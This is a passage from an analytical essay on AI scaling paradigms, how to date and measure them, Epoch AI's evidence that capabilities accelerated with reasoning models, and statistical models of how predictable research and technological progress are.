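In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model, or several different models, work on parts of a task and exchange results. Huang told Fridman that it is much easier to scale NVIDIA by hiring more employees than to scale himself. He said an agent can likewise create as many sub-agents as it needs, and he called this "multiplying AI".

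Ten agents usually use more compute than one, so if they do better, the extra compute may be the only reason. A fair comparison holds total compute constant. With 10,000 tokens for thinking, for instance, one agent could use all of them or five agents could use 2,000 each.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with groups of agents on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The researchers tried five ways of organising the agents, including a debate, a sequence and a division into subtasks, using Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models. With equal budgets for thinking, the single agent did as well as the groups or better, except when the researchers made it bad enough at using its context, which is the text it has in front of it.

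Baciak and colleagues are more optimistic about groups of agents. They cite a finding that groups whose agents changed whom they communicated with during a task beat groups with fixed communication patterns by 6.2% on average. But this compares groups with other groups, so we can't tell from it whether a single agent with the same compute would have done as well.

On present evidence, most of the gain from coordinating several agents looks like ordinary test-time compute. According to Help Net Security's *Meta's Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence*, Meta also treats this coordination as part of test-time reasoning, and uses it to improve results while keeping the waiting time about the same. This is useful because five agents working in parallel can finish sooner than one agent that does everything in order, though it doesn't save compute.

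The exception in the single-agent study leaves some room for Huang's view. A software project that takes weeks may not fit into one context as easily as a question about a film director. If a single agent stopped improving on such a project after a certain amount of compute, and a group kept improving with 100 times more compute, agents would be a separate axis. To test this, researchers would need to compare a single agent and a group with matched budgets on much longer tasks.

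The other tests mostly count against calling agents a new paradigm. Developers can run a group of agents without changing the architecture or the training objective. Huang thinks agents will produce a new source of data, because companies can keep the best of the agents' experience and train later models on it. If that turned out to be the main benefit, the gain would come through training, and running more agents would mainly be a way to collect data. The product test is the easiest for agents to pass. Huang told Fridman that OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, did for agents what ChatGPT did for generative AI.

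### First paper or first use at scale?

People who agree on a list of paradigms can still disagree about the dates. They could date a method from the first paper that describes it or from its first use at scale.

| Method | First paper | First use at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models | 2017 (the transformer) | 2020 (GPT-3) |
| RLHF | 2017 (learning from human comparisons) | 2022 (InstructGPT) |
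| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2022 (prompting) | 2024 (o1) |

The first papers on two of the three methods appeared in the same year, and the first paper on the third appeared five years later. The methods were first used at scale at two-year intervals. Only the dates of first use at scale look like a trend that a forecaster could extend, although both sets of dates describe the same methods.

Wei says that scaling next-word prediction started in 2018, the year of the first GPT model, but Sutskever begins his age of scaling in 2020, with scaling laws and GPT-3.

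The gap is longest for RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, using it on video games and simulated robots. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, came five years later. A method's first large success can easily hide its origin. Morris, for example, writes that "to my knowledge" RLHF was first proposed in InstructGPT.

Chain of thought is a harder case because the 2022 paper relied on prompting, while OpenAI trained o1 to reason. The 2022 paper is arguably part of o1's history without being its first paper. OpenAI also withheld most details of o1's training, and outsiders got a detailed recipe only when DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. When companies keep their methods secret, the first use at scale can come before the first full public description.

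Most of the lists mix the two rules. Alexander and Morris both date the transformer from its paper but date RLHF and reasoning from their use in language models. Morris says that each milestone marks the first use of a data source at scale, but the 2017 paper mainly trained transformers to translate. The large training runs on web text came later, so his own rule points to a date nearer 2020.

It is better to date a scaling paradigm from its first use at scale than from its first paper, because nobody can know that a method keeps improving over several orders of magnitude until someone has tried it. First papers still matter because the paper behind the next paradigm may have been published years ago without being recognized. In 2017, few people would have picked out learning from human comparisons as a landmark. Either rule works for calculating how often paradigms arrive, as long as the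 forecaster applies it to every entry.

### Why Kuhn's paradigms last longer

The word "paradigm" comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who used it in 1962 for something much broader than a new way to use compute. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes Kuhn's paradigm as a set of theories and methods that a scientific community accepts as a guide to inquiry. It includes exemplars, model solutions that show researchers what good problems and good answers look like, such as Newton's laws of motion in physics. Most of the time, researchers do "normal science", filling in the details of the existing paradigm. When too many problems can't be solved within it, the field enters a crisis and may move to a new paradigm.

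Dhar finds four paradigms in AI since the late 1960s: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning, and what he calls general intelligence, based on large pretrained models. In medicine, for example, engineers built expert systems by interviewing doctors and writing down rules, such as one linking excess bilirubin to a patient's pallor. This could take years, and the rules became unreliable as the systems grew. With machine learning, a program could find patterns itself in records of people with and without pneumonia, but someone still had to turn each scan into a description such as "inflammation". Deep learning could use the scan directly. A pretrained model can also combine what it has learned about pneumonia and other diseases, without separate training for each hospital.

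Each of these changes removed an obstacle that had held back the previous approach, and each changed the exemplar. Few changes meet that standard, so Dhar's periods are long. His expert systems period alone lasts about twenty years, while Wei fits both of his paradigms into the six years from 2018 to 2024. Dhar wrote in July 2023, before o1, but his standard would probably put o1 inside his fourth paradigm. The developers of o1 still started from a pretrained neural network and found a way to improve its performance, which Kuhn would have called normal science.

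Scaling paradigms also differ from Kuhn's because they accumulate instead of replacing one another. A reasoning model depends on pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking together, and pretraining did not have to fail before the other two became useful. NVIDIA can therefore add new scaling laws and keep the earlier ones.

The difference matters when people argue about whether AI "needs a new paradigm". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun as saying that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. He wants systems that predict abstract summaries of the world instead of words or pixels, which would be a change close in size to Dhar's. Another item on NVIDIA's list would not answer his objection.

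### Do new data sources mark the breaks?

Morris makes a stronger claim than the others because he says what causes the breaks. He argues that new ideas matter less than people think, and that AI jumps forward when researchers gain access to a new source of data.

Morris first argues that the ideas were old. He traces the standard measure of error in pretraining to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning behind RLHF and reasoning to methods introduced in 1992. He also thinks that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might have trained some other kind of network on web text. As evidence, he describes a group that spent about a year adapting a different architecture, the state-space model, to do the job of a well-known transformer. It performed about as well when trained on the same data. Morris concludes that there is an upper limit to what any model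 can learn from a given dataset.

The example doesn't show that either architecture is at the limit, since two architectures can reach the same score while both could still improve. It also doesn't show how much compute each would need at a much larger scale. And Morris himself says that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet. If a new method made the data usable, the method was partly responsible for the break.

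Timing is a bigger problem for his account. ImageNet fits it well, because researchers had assembled the dataset only a few years before AlexNet. But the web was already huge in the early 2000s, people could always have rated text, and calculators and compilers are decades older than o1. In these three cases the data source existed long before the breakthrough, so its existence can't explain why the breakthrough came when it did.

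Models probably had to improve before automatic checkers could be useful for training them. A checker can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so pretraining had to produce models that could solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning could make them better at it. The same is partly true of RLHF, since people can't usefully choose between two replies if both are nonsense.

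Calling a checker a data source also stretches the term. ImageNet and the web contain examples that people made, but a compiler contains none, so the model has to use compute to write the programs it learns from. If anything that gives feedback counts as data, then almost any new training method will come with a new data source, and Morris's claim is true mainly because of how he uses the word. Even then, the claim doesn't cover test-time compute, because a trained model can solve more problems by thinking for longer, without any new training data.

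Dhar's longer history gives Morris some support. Dhar lists a source of knowledge for each of his paradigms: human experts, then databases, then images and other sensory data, and finally "everything". He also says that growing supplies of data helped bring about machine learning. But the exemplar changed too, from rules to learned models, then to deep networks, and then to pretrained ones. There were only three changes of paradigm, and the source and the exemplar both changed each time, so we can't tell from the history which was responsible.

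A weaker version of Morris's claim holds up. Each new form of training on his list let models learn from a source they had not used at scale before, so it makes sense to look for the next one among untapped sources such as video. But the web, human ratings and compilers all existed for years before models could learn from them, and a forecaster who finds another such source still has to work out when models will be able to use it.

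## Does a new paradigm change the rate of AI progress?

Reasoning models are the only recent paradigm that arrived late enough for researchers to measure progress before and after it on the same tests. On most of these measures, progress has been faster since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024. How much faster depends on where the earlier period starts, and it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes made around the same time.

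### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a speed-up in four measures of capability.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks, combined into a single score per model | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time | Yes |
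| Mathematics index | Several sets of mathematics problems, some of them at research level | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks that the model must solve by writing code | No |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150. For the mathematics index, the researchers estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, so that models that took different tests can be compared. On their reference question, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. They used the logarithm of the time horizon so that a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

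They then fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which means no acceleration. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, each with its own level and slope. A third was a line to which a program could add a bend if the data justified it. The other five allowed continuous acceleration: a line with a logarithmic term added, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date.

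A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. They then repeated the test, adding one model to the fit each time, until the data ran out. They had chosen six months in advance as the main test period, and also tried shorter and longer ones. To make sure that frequent releases didn't look like faster progress, they repeated the analysis with one score per day instead of one per model, interpolating linearly between successive record-setting models. The main conclusions stayed the same.

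Across the three measures where progress sped up, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best.

Several of the continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a break at reasoning models. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because a pair of lines implies steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies that progress soon becomes infinite. Testing curves on later data guards against overfitting, but the pair of lines still had the benefit of hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

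Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months: developers used more compute at test time, did more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on this setup in training, so WeirdML may show what progress looks like away from their main targets. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could easily have gone unnoticed.

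The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate progress on real work. He reports that the length of research task AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a good reason not to treat the benchmark slope as the pace of progress on real work, but we would need similar data from before reasoning models to tell whether that progress sped up after 2024.

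### The capability trend in late 2026

Epoch AI later updated the comparison for the ECI with data up to 1 September 2026. The record score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among other models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models. At 6 points a year, a gain of that size would have taken about nine months.

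The record has kept rising at the faster rate. It rose 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates differ slightly from the fitted 14 because they use only the first and last model of each period. If progress had kept accelerating, the later rate should have been clearly higher, so the newer data favour two straight lines over an exponential or a hyperbola, at least on this index.

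By 1 September no model had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5, while the trend line had risen to about 165. A 12-week pause is not unusual, since o1 held the record for almost 15 weeks. If the trend continues, a model that sets a record at the start of 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable on the index. That doesn't show whether either company is on the trend line.

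The figure for the older models is less certain because their trend line starts with GPT-4, which was exceptionally good for its time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no later model has led the index for even a third as long. The top score therefore rose only from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year, models without reasoning gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5.

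The older models improved by 6 points a year if we start with GPT-4, but by 11 if we start with Claude 3 Opus. The second figure overstates their rate of improvement, because the period starts at the end of a lull and ends with a model that used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Even so, it suggests that part of the speed-up would have happened without reasoning models. Reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as the older ones if we start with GPT-4, and about a quarter faster if we start with Claude 3 Opus.

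An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also dated the start of the speed-up to before o1, with the record ECI score rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The April date is weak evidence on its own, because a fitted line that can change slope but not jump may bend too early when the data contain a sudden jump.

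The way Epoch classifies models makes it harder to tell what caused a change in the rate of progress. It counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so from March 2025 onwards its trend line for reasoning models is the trend line for the best models of any kind. If developers also improved their data or spent more on training during that time, those gains count towards reasoning.

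### Did reasoning models and transformers arrive suddenly?

Some forecasters think that new paradigms are part of a smooth trend, because a new method starts out poor and improves in small steps. They consider it arbitrary to call one of those steps the arrival of a paradigm. OpenAI, for example, reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview, and it kept improving the method with o1 and o3.

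Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) offers partial support. It describes the move to reasoning models as a "small paradigm shift" that made progress somewhat bumpy, but notes that the trend in METR's time horizon still looked surprisingly smooth. It suggests that separate improvements average out, so the overall trend continues while its sources change. Less than a year later, with data on more models, Epoch found strong evidence that the same trend had sped up. A trend can look smooth for months after it has changed because the first few points on a steeper line are hard to distinguish from noise.

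The ECI also shows that reasoning models arrived quite suddenly for anyone outside the companies. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points, and three months later o1 added another 6.0. These are the two largest jumps between successive records in Epoch's data since GPT-4. No record since o1 has beaten the previous one by more than 3.2 points. Development inside OpenAI may well have been gradual, but the public saw only the finished models.

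Other forecasters cite the transformer as proof that progress can be abrupt. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. A transformer can directly access every token in its context. No series of small adjustments to an LSTM's parameters would produce a transformer, and some add that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer.

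LSTM language models also follow power-law scaling. Hestness and colleagues published this result in December 2017, about two years before Kaplan and colleagues published their well-known laws for transformers. The transformer's design was also a smaller step than it looks. Researchers had introduced attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of its input, in 2014 as an addition to translation networks. The transformer's main novelty was to rely on attention alone.

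The two sides are partly talking about different things. A design can change abruptly while performance changes little, because developers usually adopt a new design once it is slightly better than the old one. The LSTM results show that scaling did not begin with the transformer, but they don't show whether the transformer gained more than LSTMs from each increase in compute. If it did, progress would have sped up without a jump in performance.

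### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured this difference in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which means a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 method's result with 1/22,000 of the compute.

Researchers took a small transformer, undid improvements such as its optimiser or its way of encoding word order one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap.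 The total gain was still less than 100-fold after including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and other changes.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible loss fell with compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for a modern transformer. These exponents imply that the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 had a similar exponent, −0.089, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any size.

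The other change that pays off mainly at scale is the one Hoffmann and colleagues made when they trained models on more text for their size. Gundlach and colleagues extended both effects to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers, as Kaplan and colleagues would have scaled them | 352 times |
| More text per parameter, following Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.7 times |
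| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All three multiplied | About 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them in orders of magnitude. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct total about 3.5 orders of magnitude, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 3.1 of these, or 88%. If the estimate of 22,000 is right, and many small improvements account for the missing factor of 6.5, the share drops to 72%. But Gundlach and colleagues also cite a critique arguing that the estimate is about ten times too high, so the missing factor may not exist.

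The total is much less certain. Their largest transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²², about 65,000 times more. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at the lower end of the measured range. LSTMs might also scale better if tuned as thoroughly as transformers. Two changes still accounted for most of the gain in the variations they tried, but they could not test this with models close to the size of those used in 2023.

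If this is right, algorithmic progress has come mostly in large jumps, yet it can look smooth from outside. For example, a developer might keep using the same mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and train with about four times more compute every year. Its models' efficiency relative to an LSTM trained to the same performance would grow about 63% a year, while they would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The steady gain over the LSTM would come from using more compute with one old invention.

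This may also explain why other histories describe algorithmic progress as gradual. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Grace, who found that improvements in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over periods of years. More recently, participants in a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as quickly as possible cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate changes, an average speedup of about 14% per change. But contestants working on a small model can find only improvements that work at that size, and the transformer's lead over the LSTM was modest at small scale.

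*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if developers have enough compute to use them. A sudden invention would then have little effect at first, and capability would rise only as fast as compute did. Compute is unlikely to limit real algorithms this strictly, but the same mechanism could make benchmark scores rise gradually even when a new paradigm is discovered suddenly.

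### How S-curves add up to a line

A steady trend can also come from a succession of methods, each producing gains that grow, shrink and then stop. In an invented example, each new method adds 13 points to an index over five years, in yearly gains of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, and a new method starts every two years. The table starts after method A's yearly gains have peaked.

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Method D | Total gain | Running total |
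|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | | | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | | 7 | 13 |
| 3 | | 3 | 3 | | 6 | 19 |
| 4 | | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 26 |
| 5 | | | 3 | 3 | 6 | 32 |

Although every method follows an S-curve, the running total stays within half a point of a straight line that rises by 6.5 points a year. A half-point difference would be undetectable on the ECI, where the 90% interval for a leading model typically extends two or three points either side of its score. The slope of the line is each method's gain divided by the time between methods, or 13 points divided by 2 years. A forecaster could extend the line without knowing anything about method E, as long as E arrived on time and its gain was about as large as the others.

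A break in the trend becomes visible if a method is late. If D never arrives and nothing replaces it, the gain falls to 6 points in year 4, 3 in year 5 and 1 in year 6. Year 4 looks normal, so a forecaster would notice the loss only about a year after D should have started. If new methods came every eight years instead of every two, five years of progress would alternate with three years without any.

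An unusually large method also affects the total gain. Suppose D is three times the size of the others, and later methods are of normal size and arrive on schedule. The total gain then rises to 9 points in year 4, 12 in year 5 and 17 in year 6, before falling to 12 in year 7, 9 in year 8 and 6 in year 9. The index stays 26 points higher than it would have been, but the rate returns to normal. A single large paradigm therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. For the rate to stay higher, later methods must also be larger or arrive more often.

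The ECI has followed the steeper line for only 21 months, from September 2024 to June 2026. That is too short to tell whether the rate has changed for good or whether reasoning models are in the steep middle of one large S-curve. The reinforcement learning curves that Khatri and colleagues measured make the S-curve a serious possibility. If reasoning models are on one, the ECI's slope should fall back towards 6 to 11 points a year unless something else sustains it.

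A replacement might not cause a visible break when it arrives. Tillman credits test-time compute with much of the recent speed-up, and believes that models' ability to think usefully for far longer than they did in training may have an even larger effect. He estimates that companies began to master this no earlier than late 2025, and the ECI shows no second bend as of June 2026. It may be too early to see one, or the new gains may already be offsetting a decline in older ones, as method D does for method C in the table.

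## Why can research progress be predictable in aggregate?

The total output of a research field can be steady even when nobody can predict when any single result will arrive, because lucky and unlucky projects partly cancel out. The overlapping S-curves example above assumed that a new method starts every two years. Real discoveries arrive irregularly, so a forecaster has to estimate how many it takes for the total to become steady.

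### Random arrivals and steady totals

A field with 10,000 research projects, each with a 4% chance of producing a notable result this year, will produce 400 notable results on average, even if nobody knows which projects will succeed. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the actual number will usually be within about 20 of that.

The standard model for such arrivals is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at an average rate. If the expected number of events in a period is N, the variance of the count is also N. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the expected count, is therefore √N, and dividing it by N gives the relative spread:

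√N / N = 1/√N

| Expected results | Typical deviation | Relative spread | Chance of no results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | Practically zero |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 37% |

Dates are much harder to forecast than counts. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the wait for the next event equals the average wait. That hardly matters in a field with 400 results a year, where the average wait is 22 hours. In a field that averages one result per decade, there is a 37% chance of waiting more than ten years and a 14% chance of waiting more than twenty.

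This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the rate, but usually they have to estimate it from past results. If a field produced n results in the last decade and the forecaster expects about n in the next, random variation in both counts makes the relative error about √(1/n + 1/n), which is 7% for n = 400 and 71% for n = 4.

### When the total is less steady

A field's progress is harder to predict than its number of results, because some results matter far more than others. Suppose a field expects 396 results worth one point each and 4 worth 100 points each. The expected total is 796 points, with a standard deviation of about 200, or 25%. The field expects 400 results, but its progress is only as predictable as that of a field expecting 16 results of equal size. Real innovations may be at least this uneven. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), a review of research on economic cycles,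 describes the sizes of innovations and the returns from them as highly skewed, and possibly without any typical size.

Progress in AI algorithms may be even more uneven, since the transformer accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The calculation above implies that the total is about as unpredictable as the sum of two equal advances, although the transformer's effect was spread over several years.

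Results may also depend on a shared cause. Suppose changes in a field's funding raise or lower every project's chance of success by about 20%. The spread for 400 expected results is then 21% instead of 5%, and it would still be 20% with a million. With 4 expected results, the same shared cause raises the spread only from 50% to 54%. In AI, many research teams depend on the chip budgets of a few companies, so their good and bad years are likely to coincide.

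Finally, the rate itself can change. A forecaster can extend a gradual rise, but past counts may give no warning of a sudden one.

### How well have cost trends held?

The best tests of aggregate prediction come from the cost of manufactured products. A product gets cheaper through many improvements in design, materials and manufacture, and its cost curve shows their combined effect. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each.

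The researchers compared six formulas for predicting costs, including a general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, under which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They judged the formulas by hindcasting, or predicting later data from earlier data, as Epoch AI did with its capability curves.

Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison. Forecasts from the remaining formulas, including Wright's and Moore's laws, lost accuracy at similar rates, with the square root of the logarithmic error growing by about 2.5% for each additional year ahead.

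Using data up to 2009, for example, they projected that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21. The ranges show only typical errors, so the actual cost could easily fall outside them.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed similarly because production also tended to grow exponentially. If cost falls in proportion to e^(−at) and cumulative production grows in proportion to e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later compared the two laws and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

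When production rises steadily, it is hard to tell whether costs fall because time passes or because companies make more of the product. Nagy and colleagues had few cases of declining production, which would have separated the two explanations. Extending an AI trend by date raises the same problem, since the trend may continue only as long as investment keeps growing.

### Progress as a random walk

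Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took most of their data from the same database, so their results are not independent confirmation. They contributed a formula for how large the errors should be. Their model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after an unusually good year, the technology stays ahead of its old trend line and continues from there.

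To forecast τ years ahead, they extended the average change over the past m years. Two things can go wrong. New shocks add τK² to the variance of the error. The estimated slope is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and because this mistake repeats every year, it adds τ²K²/m. Measured in units of the estimated K², the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction at the front accounts for K being estimated from the same few years. The table gives the square root of this expression, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

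| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

The absolute error grows with the horizon, but so does the expected progress, μτ. Leaving out the small-sample fraction, the error relative to expected progress is

(K/|μ|) × √(1/τ + 1/m)

This has the same form as the error for counts, with one term for future randomness and one for the limited historical data. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ at −0.50 and K at 0.24. A single year's shock is therefore about half as large as a typical year's progress, but over 16 years the combined shocks are only about 12% of total progress. For solar modules, with μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15, the shock is 150% of expected progress over one year and about 38% over 16.

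The test of the model covered 53 technologies and produced 6,391 forecasts, each based on five past changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so there were far fewer independent tests. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, which makes the typical error about 40% larger.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to runs of good and bad years, which make shocks less likely to cancel out. They added a parameter for this carry-over between years and chose its value, 0.63, to match the errors, which it did well at every horizon. When they estimated the carry-over from the individual technologies, they got only about 0.25, which was too low to explain the results. Their wider error bars therefore summarize past experience reasonably well, but the reason for their width is uncertain.

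With the carry-over included, they estimated a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. In the same model, a price rise in any one year is far more likely. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of prices over 17 years without being able to predict next year's price.

The cost data also include sudden changes in trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model these changes separately, but they contributed to the measured forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. At horizons beyond 11 years, they found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, although few technologies had enough data to test this.

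*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) suggests why separate inventions might produce steady exponential improvement. In its model, inventors combine existing ideas into new designs, so each success increases the number of possible combinations. The model also produces more noise in technologies that improve faster, a pattern that Farmer and Lafond found in their data. This match makes the explanation plausible, but other models could produce the same pattern.

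### Do major innovations arrive in waves?

A new scaling paradigm is more like what economists call a basic or radical innovation, which can open a new industry, than like one of these small improvements. Some economists have argued that basic innovations arrive in clusters about 50 years apart. In the 1970s, Mensch proposed that this happens because companies neglect basic innovations while their existing products are profitable and turn to them when a depression leaves no better option. If that were right, forecasters could predict when the next cluster is due.

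Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tested for such clusters by comparing the history of basic innovations with random arrivals. They combined earlier lists, counting each innovation once, at its earliest date. They then used Poisson regression to estimate an arrival rate that changes over time. Silverberg and Lehnert had earlier found that this rate grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, which multiplies it by 1.6 to 2.7 over a century.

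Even after Silverberg and Verspagen allowed for a changing rate, counts of basic innovations varied more than a Poisson process would produce. The innovations clustered, but at irregular intervals, and one busy period did not make another more likely soon afterwards. A rate that itself fluctuated at random described the data best. A forecaster should therefore use a wider range than 1/√N implies, and can't use the timing of the last cluster to predict when the next will come.

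de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a different conclusion. They fitted repeating cycles to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and found five, with lengths of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The longest had time to repeat only about three and a half times. A combination of five cycles is also flexible enough to follow many chance clusters, so I would want to see it predict innovations after 1976 before using it for forecasts.

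Long waves in the economy are not good evidence of waves in innovation. Silverberg describes a model in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate and companies adopt them gradually as they invest in new equipment. The simulated economy still shows swings lasting 40 to 60 years.

All these studies depend on subjective choices about which innovations count as basic and when each began, and lists of AI paradigms have the same weakness. Silverberg also notes that patent counts are relatively smooth, while counts of radical innovations are extremely jumpy. We would expect this from the Poisson argument, since there are many patents and few radical innovations.

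### How long do mathematical conjectures stay open?

Mathematics offers a test with clearer events, because the dates when a conjecture was proposed and settled can be identified. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports an analysis by the research group AI Impacts of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which the group collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. The analysis includes open conjectures by counting each as having lasted at least as long as it has so far.

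The share of conjectures still open fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. This implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year, no matter how long it has been open. It is almost impossible to predict when any single conjecture will be settled, because it has a one-in-four chance of being settled within 49 years and a one-in-four chance of staying open for more than 234. But mathematicians should settle about 58 out of 1,000 such conjectures in a decade, give or take 7, if the conjectures are independent.

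Bergal warns that the list is biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and especially hard conjectures may be better known. Conjectures that took a week to settle rarely become famous enough to appear on Wikipedia. The half-life therefore describes famous conjectures. There is also little data on the conjectures that took longest to settle.

The rate may also be changing. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the summer of 2025 as an inflection point in AI's mathematical abilities. Models working with varying degrees of autonomy later solved over half the problems in a test called First Proof. Scientific American reports that language models had mostly helped with the Erdős problems, a collection of often obscure open questions, by doing a kind of advanced literature search. But in at least two cases, a model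 produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

If AI doubled the yearly chance of settling a conjecture, the expected number settled in a decade would rise from 58 to about 112 out of 1,000. The old forecast would be too low by more than seven standard deviations. A large sample makes chance matter less, but it doesn't protect a forecast from a change in the underlying rate.

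### Independent discovery

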